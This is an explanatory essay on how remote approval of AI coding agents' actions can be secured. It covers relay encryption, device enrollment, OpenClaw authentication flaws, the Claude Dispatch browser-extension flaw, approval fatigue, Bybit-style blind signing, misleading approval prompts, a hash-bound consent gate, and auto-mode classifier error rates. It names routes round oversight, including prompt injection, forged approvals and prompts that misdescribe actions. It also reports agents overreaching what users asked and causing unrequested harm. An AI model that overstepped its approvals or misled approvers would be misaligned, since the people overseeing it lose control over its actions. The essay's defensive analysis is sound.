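Someone scanning the internet finds no remote-control service on the laptop, so they can't guess its password or exploit a flaw in its login page. The owner also can't expose one by mistake with a bad router setting. To avoid such exposure, OpenAI tells Codex users never to put the program's server directly on a shared or public network. For access from elsewhere, it recommends a VPN, which first admits the device to a private network.

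Closed ports did not stop SUNBURST, which arrived in an update and made its own outbound connections. They also don't stop a thief who signs in with the approver's account, or prompt injection, because the agent fetches the malicious text itself. The relay has to accept connections from the internet for all its customers, so an attacker can concentrate on that server and the people who run it instead of finding and breaking into laptops one at a time.

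This tradeoff is probably still worthwhile for a small web shop, because Anthropic and OpenAI can afford security staff who watch their servers around the clock and the shop can't. The shop's laptop is less likely to be hit by a random attack, but a breach at the vendor could now affect it along with many other machines. Polling is a good reason to prefer these products to a laptop with an exposed port, but it doesn't verify who sent a command.

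OpenChamber also lets the owner avoid the relay by limiting a phone to the home network, where it connects directly over Wi-Fi. The phone then can't be used as a remote control outside the home and receives no notifications. This may not matter to someone who approves actions at home, but the approver on the train would never see the DNS request.

### Keeping messages secret from the relay

With end-to-end encryption, the phone and laptop hold the keys, and the relay server passes along data it can't decrypt. If the encryption also authenticates each message, it prevents forgery as signing a verdict does, but it also protects requests and commands. A compromised relay could still hold messages back and see when the devices communicate.

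Happy, an open-source phone client for Claude Code, works this way. In *Show HN*, ex3ndr introduced it as the weekend project of four people who wanted to leave their desks while the agent worked. According to the project description, the encryption keys never leave the user's device, and the server can't decrypt messages even if someone compromises it. Outsiders can check these claims in the public code, but most users will have to rely on someone else's assessment.

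The laptop and phone first need to know that they have each other's real keys. If they accept whatever keys the relay sends, a malicious relay can substitute its own keys and read everything they send each other. A QR code can prevent this by carrying the key, or a way to check it, directly from the laptop's screen to the phone's camera.

Codex uses a registry for part of its traffic. Vaughan (2026), in *Noise Protocol Relay Channels in Codex CLI v0.141*, quotes a release note saying that "remote executors", separate environments in which Codex runs commands, now use end-to-end encrypted relay channels. These are based on Noise, a framework for secure connections that the WireGuard VPN also uses. According to the developers, each executor creates an identity when it starts and registers its public key. Codex fetches fresh information from the registry before it connects, and the executor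 completes the connection only after Codex's key passes a check. The software also rejects replayed messages. The encryption keeps the relay from reading the traffic, but both sides now depend on the registry, and someone who controlled it might be able to vouch for a false key. The release note concerns these executors. OpenAI calls the relay for phones "secure" but doesn't say that it is end-to-end encrypted.

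Encryption between phone and laptop doesn't hide the conversation from the company that runs the model. Happy's server can't read the conversation, but Claude Code still has to send it to the model in readable form. Happy's users must also trust the project's software on both devices, since a malicious update could copy the keys, and SUNBURST showed how far a malicious update can spread. If Anthropic added end-to-end encryption to Remote Control, customers would gain little secrecy from Anthropic itself. The change would mainly stop an intruder who controlled only the relay from forging approvals.

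End-to-end encryption makes adding a device less convenient. Remote Control can show a session in a newly signed-in browser because Anthropic's server holds a readable transcript. With end-to-end encryption, a new device needs a key as well as a login, and normally has to get the key from a device that already has one. Synchronization is still possible. Happy, for example, stores the history in encrypted form, and users can read it on their phones even when the laptop is offline.

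A relay that can't read messages also can't scan them for leaked passwords or planted instructions, and a company can't use it to keep a readable record of approvals. The laptop has to do the scanning and record-keeping before it encrypts the messages. Claude Code already does part of this when it masks credentials in prompts for a chat app.

Recovery is the hardest part to make convenient. An approver who loses the phone can pair a new one with the laptop. If they lose every device that holds the key and have no backup, resetting the account password won't restore the encrypted history. An operator that can restore the history must have some access to the keys, and an attacker might gain that access by deceiving the operator's support staff. Losing the history matters little for one DNS change, since the agent can request approval again, but a company that must prove who approved a payment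 needs its own copy of the record.

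## How the system decides who may command or approve

Encryption can stop a relay from changing the approver's answer, but the gate still has to decide whose answers to accept. When an "allow" arrives, the gate has only the login, token or signature that came with it, and each of these is evidence of something slightly different. Whether the sender may approve a DNS change, for example, depends on a list the company keeps rather than on any of these.

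### What each kind of proof shows

Signing in to an account proves that somebody had the password, or whatever else the service asked for, at that moment. If the approver signs in to the Claude app on Monday and the DNS request arrives on Thursday, Monday's login is weak evidence of who is holding the phone when the request arrives.

When a command or approval arrives days after login, the service usually checks a bearer token, a session credential that the app or browser received at login and sends with every later request. The token proves only that the sender has a copy of it, and the sender could be the approver, a thief or a program running in the approver's browser. A thief with the token often needs no password or one-time code, because the service already asked for those at login.

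A service can get more evidence about who is sending a command or approval by enrolling the sender's phone. During enrollment, the phone creates a matching pair of keys, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the service. To check the phone later, the service sends it a random number. The phone signs the number with its private key, and the service verifies the signature with the public key. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded signature because each check uses a different number. Many phones keep the private key in a security chip that signs with the key but doesn't release it, so even malware on the phone can't easily copy it. The signature proves that the phone took part, but someone other than its owner may have been using it.

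A fresh act of consent is something the person does in response to the current request, such as touching a fingerprint reader or pressing the button on a security key. It proves that someone able to unlock the device was there a moment ago, but it proves less about what they meant. People touch fingerprint readers all day, and a touch that opens an app isn't agreement to move a web shop. The system has to ask at the right moment and show what the touch will authorize.

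Stronger proof of identity takes more effort, so it makes sense to match the proof to the risk of the request. Reading the agent's progress might need only a login, giving it a new task might need an enrolled phone, and the DNS change might need a fingerprint as well. A stop command should need very little proof, because a false one only interrupts some work, while someone may lose their mailbox if a real one gets stuck at a login page.

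### Three checks that OpenClaw missed

In early 2026, OpenClaw had three flaws in which the software asked for proof but didn't check it. All three concerned connections to its gateway, the program through which the owner's apps reach the agent.

The first flaw was on the owner's side of the connection. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, OpenClaw before version 2026.1.29 accepted a gateway address from outside, connected to it without asking the user, and sent a token. It didn't check that the address belonged to the owner's gateway, so the token could go to a stranger. Version 2026.1.29 fixed this.

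OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, describes the second flaw. The gateway was supposed to verify the identity of each connecting device, but it skipped that check if the connection included a token, without testing whether the token was valid. An attacker could therefore connect without a paired device and potentially gain an operator's access. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.2, which also added the missing permission check on chat approvals.

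In the third case, CVE-2026-22172, the gateway let a connection declare its own privileges without checking them against what the owner had granted, so a connection with a limited role could claim a more powerful one. To fix this, the gateway should look up each connection's privileges in its own records and ignore any claim that exceeds them.

These flaws show up only when someone tests what the software should refuse. A developer who tested OpenClaw with the right gateway, a valid token and legitimate privileges would have seen everything work. A company choosing an approval system could ask the vendor for tests of whether it rejects expired tokens, unknown phones, and known phones that request too many privileges.

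### When a web login can command a computer

Anthropic launched Claude Dispatch in March 2026 to let people send tasks from a phone to the Claude Desktop app, according to its *Release notes*. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, written for the security company Forever Security, reported that a signed-in session on Anthropic's website was enough to command an agent on someone's computer through Dispatch.

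The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) gives the researchers' account of Anthropic's response. They reported the flaw on 14 May. Five days later, Anthropic accepted it as valid but closed the report as a duplicate of an issue it had already found. On 13 October, Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month.

Dispatch was still available at the end of October. In early November, Anthropic's help page, *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, said the feature was closed to new users but existing users could continue "for now". *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Anthropic emailed users on 30 November to announce a gradual shutdown from 7 December. *Claude Dispatch migrieren* (Januschewsky, 2026), citing the updated help page, explains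 that each account gets seven days' notice before Dispatch stops accepting messages and pairing phones. As of 5 December 2026, the shutdown has not begun. It is due to begin almost seven months after the researchers' report.

That is a long time for a known flaw in a remote-control feature, even one in limited beta. The help page also advised users to learn how to disconnect or revoke access quickly before they turned Dispatch on, but The Hacker News pointed out that the page didn't explain how.

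Retiring Dispatch removes one route to the desktop. Weizman argues that a signed-in web session does not by itself show that the user authorized a command, and says that Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions have the same weakness. The write-up doesn't include a test of either, so this remains a claim about their design. It is plausible because Remote Control lets a website or phone app direct an agent on a laptop, and by default Anthropic requires no proof beyond the signed-in account.

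*Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a related problem in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. In July, the security firm Manifold Security found that other extensions could get it to perform tasks involving Gmail and calendars. Anthropic's release notes through 6 November list no fix, but they are mostly feature announcements, so Anthropic could have repaired the extension without mentioning it there.

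### Passkeys

A passkey uses the same kind of key pair as an enrolled phone, but for logging in to a website. The device signs after the person unlocks it with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and the browser ties each passkey to one site's address. If the approver follows a link to an imitation of claude.ai, the browser has no passkey for that address, so the fake site gets nothing it can use. Passwords and one-time codes lack this protection because people can type them into any page.

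Apple, Google and several password managers can sync passkeys between a person's devices, which helps a lot after losing a phone. A synced passkey is therefore evidence of access to the person's cloud account or password manager, but weaker evidence that they are using a particular phone. A company that wants the DNS change to come from a specific phone needs a key that stays on that phone.

### How Trusted Devices works

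On 25 June 2026, Anthropic added Trusted Devices, a Remote Control setting that requires more than a signed-in account. It came first to Team and Enterprise plans, and people on individual paid plans can now turn it on too. It is still in beta and off by default. According to Anthropic, once the setting is on, a person needs an enrolled device and a recent sign-in to view or steer a Remote Control session from the website, the phone app or Claude Desktop.

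Suppose the owner of the web shop's Claude organization turns the setting on. It applies to every member, because Anthropic doesn't offer it for single teams or projects. The next time the approver opens a new session from the phone, the app asks them to enroll it. If they haven't signed in recently, they must first complete the full login, including the company's single sign-on if it has one. The phone then gets its own credential, and Anthropic stores the public key along with the device's display name, platform and time of enrollment. Each browser, phone and desktop app enrolls separately.

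Without the full-login requirement, any signed-in browser could enroll itself. A thief with an old session credential could then quietly join the list, which would protect the thief's access too.

The sign-in must also be no more than 18 hours old. After that, the approver confirms their presence with Face ID, Touch ID, Windows Hello or a passkey, which refreshes the session immediately. Someone without any of these can use a hardware security key or sign in again. The biometric check runs on the device, and Anthropic never receives the fingerprint or face data. In ordinary use, this means about one prompt a day, since a sign-in at 8 a.m. lasts until 2 a.m. the next day.

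The laptop that runs Claude Code gets its credential automatically when the developer signs in there. Members can see their enrolled devices in their account settings and remove one, which revokes its credential immediately. Credentials also expire if a device doesn't renew them, so unused devices are eventually removed from the list. If an approver loses their phone and can't sign in anywhere else, an administrator can revoke all of their sessions and devices together, but individual plans have no administrator.

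Trusted Devices does not apply to sessions that were already running when the owner turned it on. An agent can work on one task for a long time, so an owner who turns on the setting because they suspect a theft should also end any running sessions.

### What Trusted Devices would stop

The setting works best against a thief who copies a session credential and tries it on their own computer, because that computer isn't on the list and adding it takes a full login. It should also protect against a browser the approver left signed in on a relative's computer. These are probably the likeliest ways for a small shop to lose control of an agent. The approver only has to glance at the phone once a day, so anyone who uses Remote Control for real work has good reason to turn the setting on.

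Anthropic describes no step in which an existing device or an administrator approves a new device, so a thief who can complete the approver's full login can apparently enroll their own phone. Trusted Devices is therefore about as strong as the login it relies on. That login is strong if employees use passkeys through the company's identity provider, but if it depends on access to a mailbox, someone who takes over the mailbox may end up with a trusted device.

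The 18-hour limit also leaves a gap. It checks only that the approver signed in or confirmed their presence recently, so they can approve the DNS change at three in the afternoon without confirming again. Someone who picks up the approver's unlocked phone at four can approve the next request too. Anthropic could require a fingerprint for every decision, but an agent may produce dozens of requests a day, and people who touch the sensor that often stop reading the requests. A better compromise would be to require a fingerprint only for actions that are hard to undo, but Trusted Devices doesn't make that distinction.

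Malware on an enrolled device is the hardest case, and Anthropic's documentation doesn't discuss it. The malware runs on a device where the approver has already passed both checks. It may be unable to copy the private key out of a security chip, but it doesn't need to if it can act through the browser or app that uses the key. The biometric prompt could block it about once a day, until the approver next passes the check for their own purposes. A hostile browser extension has much the same advantage. If Weizman is right about Remote Control, Trusted Devices should block an extension in a home browser that the approver never enrolled, but probably not one in the browser they use for approvals every day.

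A company can reduce this risk by having approvers enroll only their phones. Phones isolate apps from each other more strictly than desktop computers do, and the Claude phone app doesn't run in a browser alongside extensions. If people must approve from a desktop browser, the Forever Security researchers recommend treating extensions like any other installed software, by controlling which ones employees install and reviewing updates that ask for more access.

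The setting covers only Remote Control and Cowork's access to the computer. If the approver has also connected Telegram to the session, a "yes" from the Telegram account still counts as approval without an enrolled device. The setting also doesn't protect against prompt injection, which can lead an authorized person to approve a wrong address on an enrolled phone.

### Prompts that nobody asked for

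An attacker can also get past phone confirmation by sending requests until the user accepts one. After a breach in September 2022, Uber said that the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. Each login attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and after refusing at first, the contractor accepted one. The attacker then got into other employees' accounts and internal tools, and changed Uber's DNS settings so that some internal sites showed employees a graphic image.

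The second factor worked as intended, since no login succeeded until someone with the right phone approved it. But approving took one tap and would also stop the phone from buzzing.

Number matching makes a careless yes harder. The login screen shows a short number, and the person has to type it into the app on the phone. A contractor who isn't logging in has no login screen to look at and so doesn't know the number. Microsoft made this the standard for push approvals in its Authenticator app in 2023, with two-digit numbers. A random guess then succeeds about once in a hundred tries. Someone who guessed at 20 prompts in a row just to be rid of them would let the attacker in with a probability of

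1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

so a service should also limit how many prompts it sends. The bigger weakness is that the attacker can see the number and may persuade the victim to enter it, for example by pretending to be from the IT department.

SP 800-63B-4, the 2025 edition of NIST's authentication guidelines, tightened the rules for logins that use a second device reached over a separate channel. The person can no longer approve a login by comparing secrets on the two devices and tapping, but must transfer the secret from one device to the other, for example by typing a number. NIST says it made the change because some people approve requests without comparing anything, including people worn down by repeated prompts. Typing a number still doesn't make a login phishing-resistant by NIST's definition, because the person could type it for an impostor. Services must offer a phishing-resistant option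 at the middle of NIST's three assurance levels and require one at the top. Passkeys can be phishing-resistant, but NIST excludes those that sync between devices from the top level, where the private key must not be exportable.

These rules are for logging in, and they only partly carry over to agents. An employee who gets an unexpected login prompt during dinner has good reason to be suspicious, but the approver on the train expects prompts they didn't start, because the agent starts them. Number matching doesn't work well there either, since the number would be on the laptop's screen and the approver is using the phone because they aren't near the laptop. The five-letter ID in Claude Code's chat relay can't replace number matching, because it arrives in the same chat as the request.

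Number matching fits enrollment better, since the person normally has both devices in front of them. For approvals, the gate can do more by limiting repeated requests. If the approver refuses the DNS change, the gate could automatically refuse the same change for the next hour. It could also pause the agent once it has a set number of open requests. An attacker who can make the agent repeat a request would then have one or two chances to wear down the approver instead of fifty. Recognizing the same action in a slightly different form is hard, and a crude rule will sometimes block a legitimate retry after the agent has corrected a mistake.

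### Why device keys must be replaceable

Passkeys and enrolled devices are secure only if nobody can work out a private key from the public one or forge a signature without the private key. A large enough quantum computer could do both for the signature schemes that most phones and security keys use today. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024 so that organizations can switch before such a machine exists. The current schemes could also fail sooner if someone finds a mathematical weakness that an ordinary computer can exploit.

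Passkeys are still far better than passwords and worth using. But a company that builds an approval system now should expect to replace every device key in it, possibly at short notice.

To change signature algorithms, the gate has to store each key's type with the key and accept both the old and new types during the changeover. Approvers need time to enroll new keys before the company revokes the old ones, or nobody will be able to approve anything. Afterwards the gate has to refuse the old type completely, because an attacker will use the weakest signature it still accepts. A phone may get the new algorithm in a software update, but some hardware can't make the change, so an older security key may need replacing.

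For routine replacement, each old key can sign for its successor. But if someone can forge the old key's signatures, they can enroll a key of their own in the same way, so the approver should then prove who they are by some other means. For a small company, it may be easiest to enroll the new phones in the office.

If the gate keeps signed verdicts to show who approved what, those verdicts stop being good evidence once other people can forge the signatures. Before that happens, the company can preserve the older records as evidence by signing the whole log with a new algorithm, which establishes what the log contained when it was signed.

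Trusted Devices is fairly well suited to such a change. Its credentials already expire, enrollment takes one step after login, and an administrator can revoke a member's devices and have that person enroll them again. If a product had one permanent key built into its hardware, its owner would have to return it to the manufacturer or discard it.

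## How the approver can know what will run

An approver with strong, up-to-date device keys can still authorize the wrong action, because a valid signature is not evidence of what was on the screen. In February 2025, authorized employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used genuine keys to approve a transfer that lost the exchange about $1.5 billion.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large amount of ether, a cryptocurrency, in a cold wallet, which stays offline for safety. On 21 February it set out to move some to an online wallet. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that such transfers needed signatures from several employees, who used a website run by an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. The site displayed a routine transfer to the expected destination, but the transaction the employees signed gave thieves control of the cold wallet. According to The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack*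 (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, chief executive Ben Zhou logged on that night to approve the transfer. Thirty minutes later the finance chief phoned him about the theft.

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) reports that an international sanctions monitoring team came to the same conclusion and estimated the loss at $1.4 billion.

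According to DL News, the security firm Sygnia investigated the theft, traced it to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure, and found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure. The intruders had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used that access to falsify what Bybit's employees saw. They did not target Safe's other customers.

The employees had one more chance to catch the fraud, on the hardware wallets that held their keys. Zhou was the last to sign, and Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that he admitted he hadn't fully checked the transaction on his device. His lapse is understandable, because these devices often show a complicated transaction as raw data that few people can interpret. The industry calls approving such data "blind signing". Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers also run a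 verification program on a separate, secure computer and compare its result with the hardware wallet's, byte by byte. That would probably have exposed the fraud, but it is a demanding check for people who think they are approving a routine transfer.

Requiring several signatures protects against one careless or dishonest employee. At Bybit, all the signers relied on the same falsified website, so the extra signatures gave no independent check of where the money would go. Bybit's automated system for detecting suspicious withdrawals didn't stop the theft either. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that investigators had frozen or recovered about $40 million, less than 3% of the amount stolen.

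Stronger proof of identity wouldn't have helped, because the signers were who they claimed to be. An approver with an enrolled phone and a fresh fingerprint check could make the same mistake if the phone displayed the wrong DNS change.

### Whose problem is a misleading prompt?

The security firms Checkmarx, in 2025, and Wiz, in 2026, found that the approval prompts of several coding agents could misdescribe the action that would run. The vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw in their products.

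Anthropic classified Checkmarx's report as informational. Microsoft received one too and closed it without a fix because the behavior didn't meet its criteria for a vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*.

Wiz reported its finding to six vendors in early 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Amazon Web Services, Cursor and Google treated it as a vulnerability and shipped fixes. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but hadn't shipped a fix when Wiz published in July. Anthropic replied that the case was outside its threat model (the set of attacks it designs the product to withstand) because a user who trusts a folder and then approves an edit is responsible for that decision. It also told Wiz that it had added a relevant warning to Claude Code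 in February, after an internal review and a few days before Wiz's report arrived.

Anthropic's position has some merit. A developer who trusts a hostile project is in trouble with or without an agent, since building or testing the project usually runs its code. A vendor can't promise that every file in a stranger's project is what it appears to be, and if a product warned about everything, users would soon ignore its warnings.

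A developer decides whether to trust a folder before the agent has proposed anything. That decision doesn't settle every later action, which is why later prompts exist. If a prompt leaves out a fact that would have changed the user's answer, it is hard to say that the user decided to allow what happened. Trust in the folder is even weaker evidence of consent when the approver is remote, because a colleague may have been the one who trusted it.

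The case for fixing misleading prompts therefore seems stronger, and the vendors differ less in practice than one would expect from the argument. Anthropic did ship a warning, and its October rule against approving a blocked call that doesn't fit on the screen follows the same reasoning as the other vendors' fixes.

### What you see is what you sign

Cryptographers ran into this problem with digital signatures. A signature covers the bytes of a document, but the signer sees an image of it drawn by software. If the software draws the wrong image, the signature is valid for something the signer never saw. The principle "what you see is what you sign" requires the display to match the signed content. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes how banking devices and hardware wallets apply this principle. The component that holds the key sends the transaction details directly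 to a trusted display, so malware on the computer can't change them on the way.

The EU's dynamic linking rule applies the principle to online payments. Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* ties each authentication code to one amount and payee. It also requires the payment provider to protect the integrity of the information shown to the payer, from when the code is created until it is used.

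The Bybit theft shows why both requirements matter. The signatures were correctly bound to the thieves' transaction. Binding prevents anyone from changing the action after approval, but it doesn't help if the display was false when the person approved.

The original EU text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), also covers payments whose final amount the payer doesn't yet know, as when a hotel blocks money on a card. The payer then agrees to a maximum. An approver could similarly let an agent point the web shop at either of two named servers until six o'clock, which would avoid a second prompt if the first server failed.

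Batches are harder for the approver to check. One code can authorize many payments if it is specific to the total amount and the payees. In a question to the EBA, someone pointed out that a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. Software can bind a code to all of them, but no payer will read them all. Agents create the same problem when they put forty steps in one script. If one step is a DNS change and the other thirty-nine are file operations, the gate could take the DNS change out of the script and request approval for it separately, so the approver doesn't have to search for it.

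The EU is replacing the law behind these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation, which the Council adopted on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, so the current rules should last until at least the second half of 2028. The new regulation also covers verification of payee, in which a bank checks that the payee's name matches the account number. A similar check would be useful for DNS, because few people recognize a server by its numerical address.

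### Four conditions for agents

Weng adapts "what you see is what you sign" to agents and calls it Consent Integrity. The principle is harder to apply to agents than to payments because an attacker may control the software that describes an action to the approver. Planted text can influence whatever the agent writes, including that description. The action can also be hard to interpret, since the effect of a command may depend on a file that the command doesn't show.

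Weng sets four conditions for every consequential action:

1. A trusted component outside the agent works out the description from the action itself and ignores what the agent says about it.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go or whether a deletion is permanent.
3. The request and the answer travel over a path where the agent can't alter the display, cover it or answer for the person.
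4. No other action can run under the consent given for this one.

The trusted component is a gate that also writes the approval prompt. It may also show the agent's explanation, but only if it is labeled as untrusted.

Claude Code's approval prompt shows the exact command beside the description, so Weng's description of current approval prompts as summaries written by the agent is too broad. Showing the exact command largely meets the first condition, but it doesn't meet the second if the approver can't tell what the command does. Anthropic now cleans up the text before it goes to a phone, which solves only part of that problem.

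No software can fully meet the second condition, because no analyzer can work out in advance what every program will do. Weng therefore requires only that the gate mark an action as uninspectable or high-risk when the analyzer can't classify it. The approver may then get a prompt that explains very little, but the gate never presents an action as safe just because the analyzer couldn't classify it. The design tries to eliminate the silent bypass, in which a dangerous action runs without the gate displaying the danger or marking the action as uninspectable.

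### Binding with a hash

Weng's prototype uses a hash to meet the fourth condition. A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, which serves as its fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing one digit of a server address gives a completely different one. A common length is 256 bits, which allows

2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷

possible values. With a sound hash function of that length, nobody can realistically construct a second action that has the same hash as the first.

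When the approver approves an action, the gate stores a hash of it. Before running an action under that approval, the gate computes the hash again and refuses the action if the two hashes differ. Weng tested this with three actions that changed after approval, and the prototype refused all three. The paper rightly presents this result as a demonstration that the code works, since a correctly implemented hash comparison would almost certainly catch such changes.

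Claude Code's five-letter request ID can't show the approver whether the request was altered on its way to the phone, because the ID is random and would stay the same if someone changed the text.

A hash covers only what the designer puts into it. For the DNS change, that should include the domain, the type of record, the new address and the account at the DNS provider. If the hash left out the domain, an approval for the company's test site could also be used to redirect its shop. Adding a request number and an expiry time prevents anyone from reusing the approval later. If an action runs a script, the hash has to cover the script's contents as well as its name, because the file could change while the approver is reading.

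The gate also has to put the data into one standard form before hashing it. Otherwise, two descriptions of the same change that differ only in field order or spacing would produce different hashes, and the gate would block an action the approver had allowed.

The approver's phone should also receive the details of the action and use them both to build its display and to compute the hash, so that its signature covers what the approver saw. If the relay server instead sent the display text and a separate hash to sign, a compromised relay could combine the text of a harmless change with the hash of a harmful one. The approver would then sign the harmful change with a genuine key, as Bybit's employees did.

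The Telegram relay can't do this, because an ordinary chat app doesn't compute or sign anything for Claude Code.

### What the prototype caught

The prototype is about 500 lines of Python. Weng tested it on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs, which other people had compiled. It flagged 90.0% of the commands and silently passed the other 133.

The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 cases, roughly three in ten of the abuses, and marked another 792, about six in ten, as uninspectable. Most of the flags would have given an approver very little information, because they showed only that the software couldn't determine what was wrong.

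The prototype treated ordinary commands similarly. In a second public catalogue, with 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable and would have asked for approval of 95.9%. A prompt was slightly more likely for a normal command than for an abuse, so its appearance alone told an approver nothing useful. A named danger was more informative, appearing for about 30% of the abuses but only about 9% of the ordinary commands, some of which, such as deletions, deserved the warning.

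Both results depend heavily on the prototype's trust list, the programs it allows to run without a prompt if it detects no danger in the command. Every abuse that passed silently used a program on the list, while most of the uninspectable commands used programs that weren't on it. Shortening the list would reduce the silent passes but produce more prompts, and lengthening it would do the opposite. Weng concludes that a gate that examines actions only as they leave the agent will always face this tradeoff, though its designers can choose where to strike the balance.

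The 87.0% figure probably overstates the burden in daily work, because the catalogue of ordinary commands covers 6,503 tools, while a web developer's agent is likely to use the same few dozen all day. The company could add those to the trust list and get far fewer prompts, though each addition would give an attacker one more program to misuse.

The 10.0% may be slightly optimistic. Weng reduced it from 15.0% by improving the analyzer and reports the improvement on the same catalogue, so the analyzer might miss unfamiliar abuses more often. An earlier version let nothing through on test cases that Weng wrote but missed common abuses of trusted programs. A company choosing an approval product should therefore ask who wrote the tests behind any perfect score.

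The prototype also leaves out two essential parts of the design: the operating-system controls that would force every consequential action through the gate, and a trusted path to the approver. Weng assumes both. The tests used a program that imitated a compromised agent instead of a commercial product, and had no human participants. The results are evidence about how well software can describe an action, but they don't show that a real agent couldn't bypass the gate or that a person would understand the description.

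### How often people say yes

Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't agree to everything. But plans come up only occasionally and invite discussion, while permission prompts can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. People who see that many prompts tend to stop reading them, which security engineers call approval fatigue. It can develop without an attacker, whereas in Uber's case an attacker wore down a contractor with a flood of login requests.

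Anthropic tested how closely people read permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

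The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and people may be more careful with their employer's live web shop. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, more than six in seven testers approved a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, so people would have to be far more careful at work to supervise reliably.

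Approval fatigue also affects how much protection Weng's design would give in practice. The prototype flagged 90.0% of the abuses, but a flag only helps if the person then refuses. If people responded to its prompts as Anthropic's testers did, the share of abuses stopped early in a session would be

0.90 × 0.17 ≈ 0.15

and after 50 prompts it would be

0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

A prompt that names the danger might work better than this. Nobody has tested that, but such prompts would probably keep their effect only if approvers saw them rarely.

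Many users turn off approval prompts to avoid the interruptions, so a system that requires approval for every action may end up with no approval checks at all. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that in June almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance.

### Letting software answer the routine prompts

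Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which uses an AI classifier to decide whether an action may run. Since 14 August, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from this input so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The reasoning is the same as in Weng's first condition, but here a model makes the decision and no person sees the action.

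In the study with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

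The classifier doesn't escape the tradeoff between missed dangers and false alarms either. It works in two stages, a quick filter and a slower review of whatever the filter stops. Anthropic published error rates for an earlier version, using 10,000 ordinary tool calls and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
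|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more overreaching actions through. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases. If an agent takes 200 actions in a working day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about one mistaken block. At the rate Weng measured for ordinary commands, the prototype would request approval for 192 of them. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used very different commands, but the gap is large enough to explain why companies prefer a classifier for routine work.

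In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had already agreed to. For the web shop, it might interpret an instruction to "get the new server live" as consent to a DNS change, although the employee hadn't mentioned DNS or seen the address. Binding a verdict to one exact change rules out that interpretation.

Payment law is a sensible model for deciding when an agent can act without asking for approval. The European Commission's regulation lets providers omit strong authentication for some low-value purchases and for repeated payments to a payee the customer has already confirmed. They may also omit it when real-time analysis rates a payment as low-risk, but only up to limits that depend on fraud rates, which they must monitor. A company could similarly let its agents edit files under version control without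 asking, record how often those edits cause damage, and bring back the approval prompts if the rate rises.

A DNS change for a live shop shouldn't be among the exceptions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The classifier also lacks information that the approver has. Pointing the domain to the right server looks almost the same as pointing it to an attacker's, and only someone who knows which machine the company rented may be able to tell the difference.

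### The DNS request under the four conditions

The web shop can avoid much of Weng's difficulty by giving the agent a tool for DNS changes instead of a general shell and the provider's password. Like a payment, a call to that tool has a few named fields, so the gate doesn't have to work out what a script will do. As with any gate, the agent must have no other route to the DNS provider.

The gate then builds the request from sources that the agent can't rewrite:

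| Line on the phone | Where the gate gets it |
|---|---|
| Domain, record type and new address | The tool call it is holding |
| Current address | Its own DNS lookup |
| Name of the server at the new address | The company's list of its servers |
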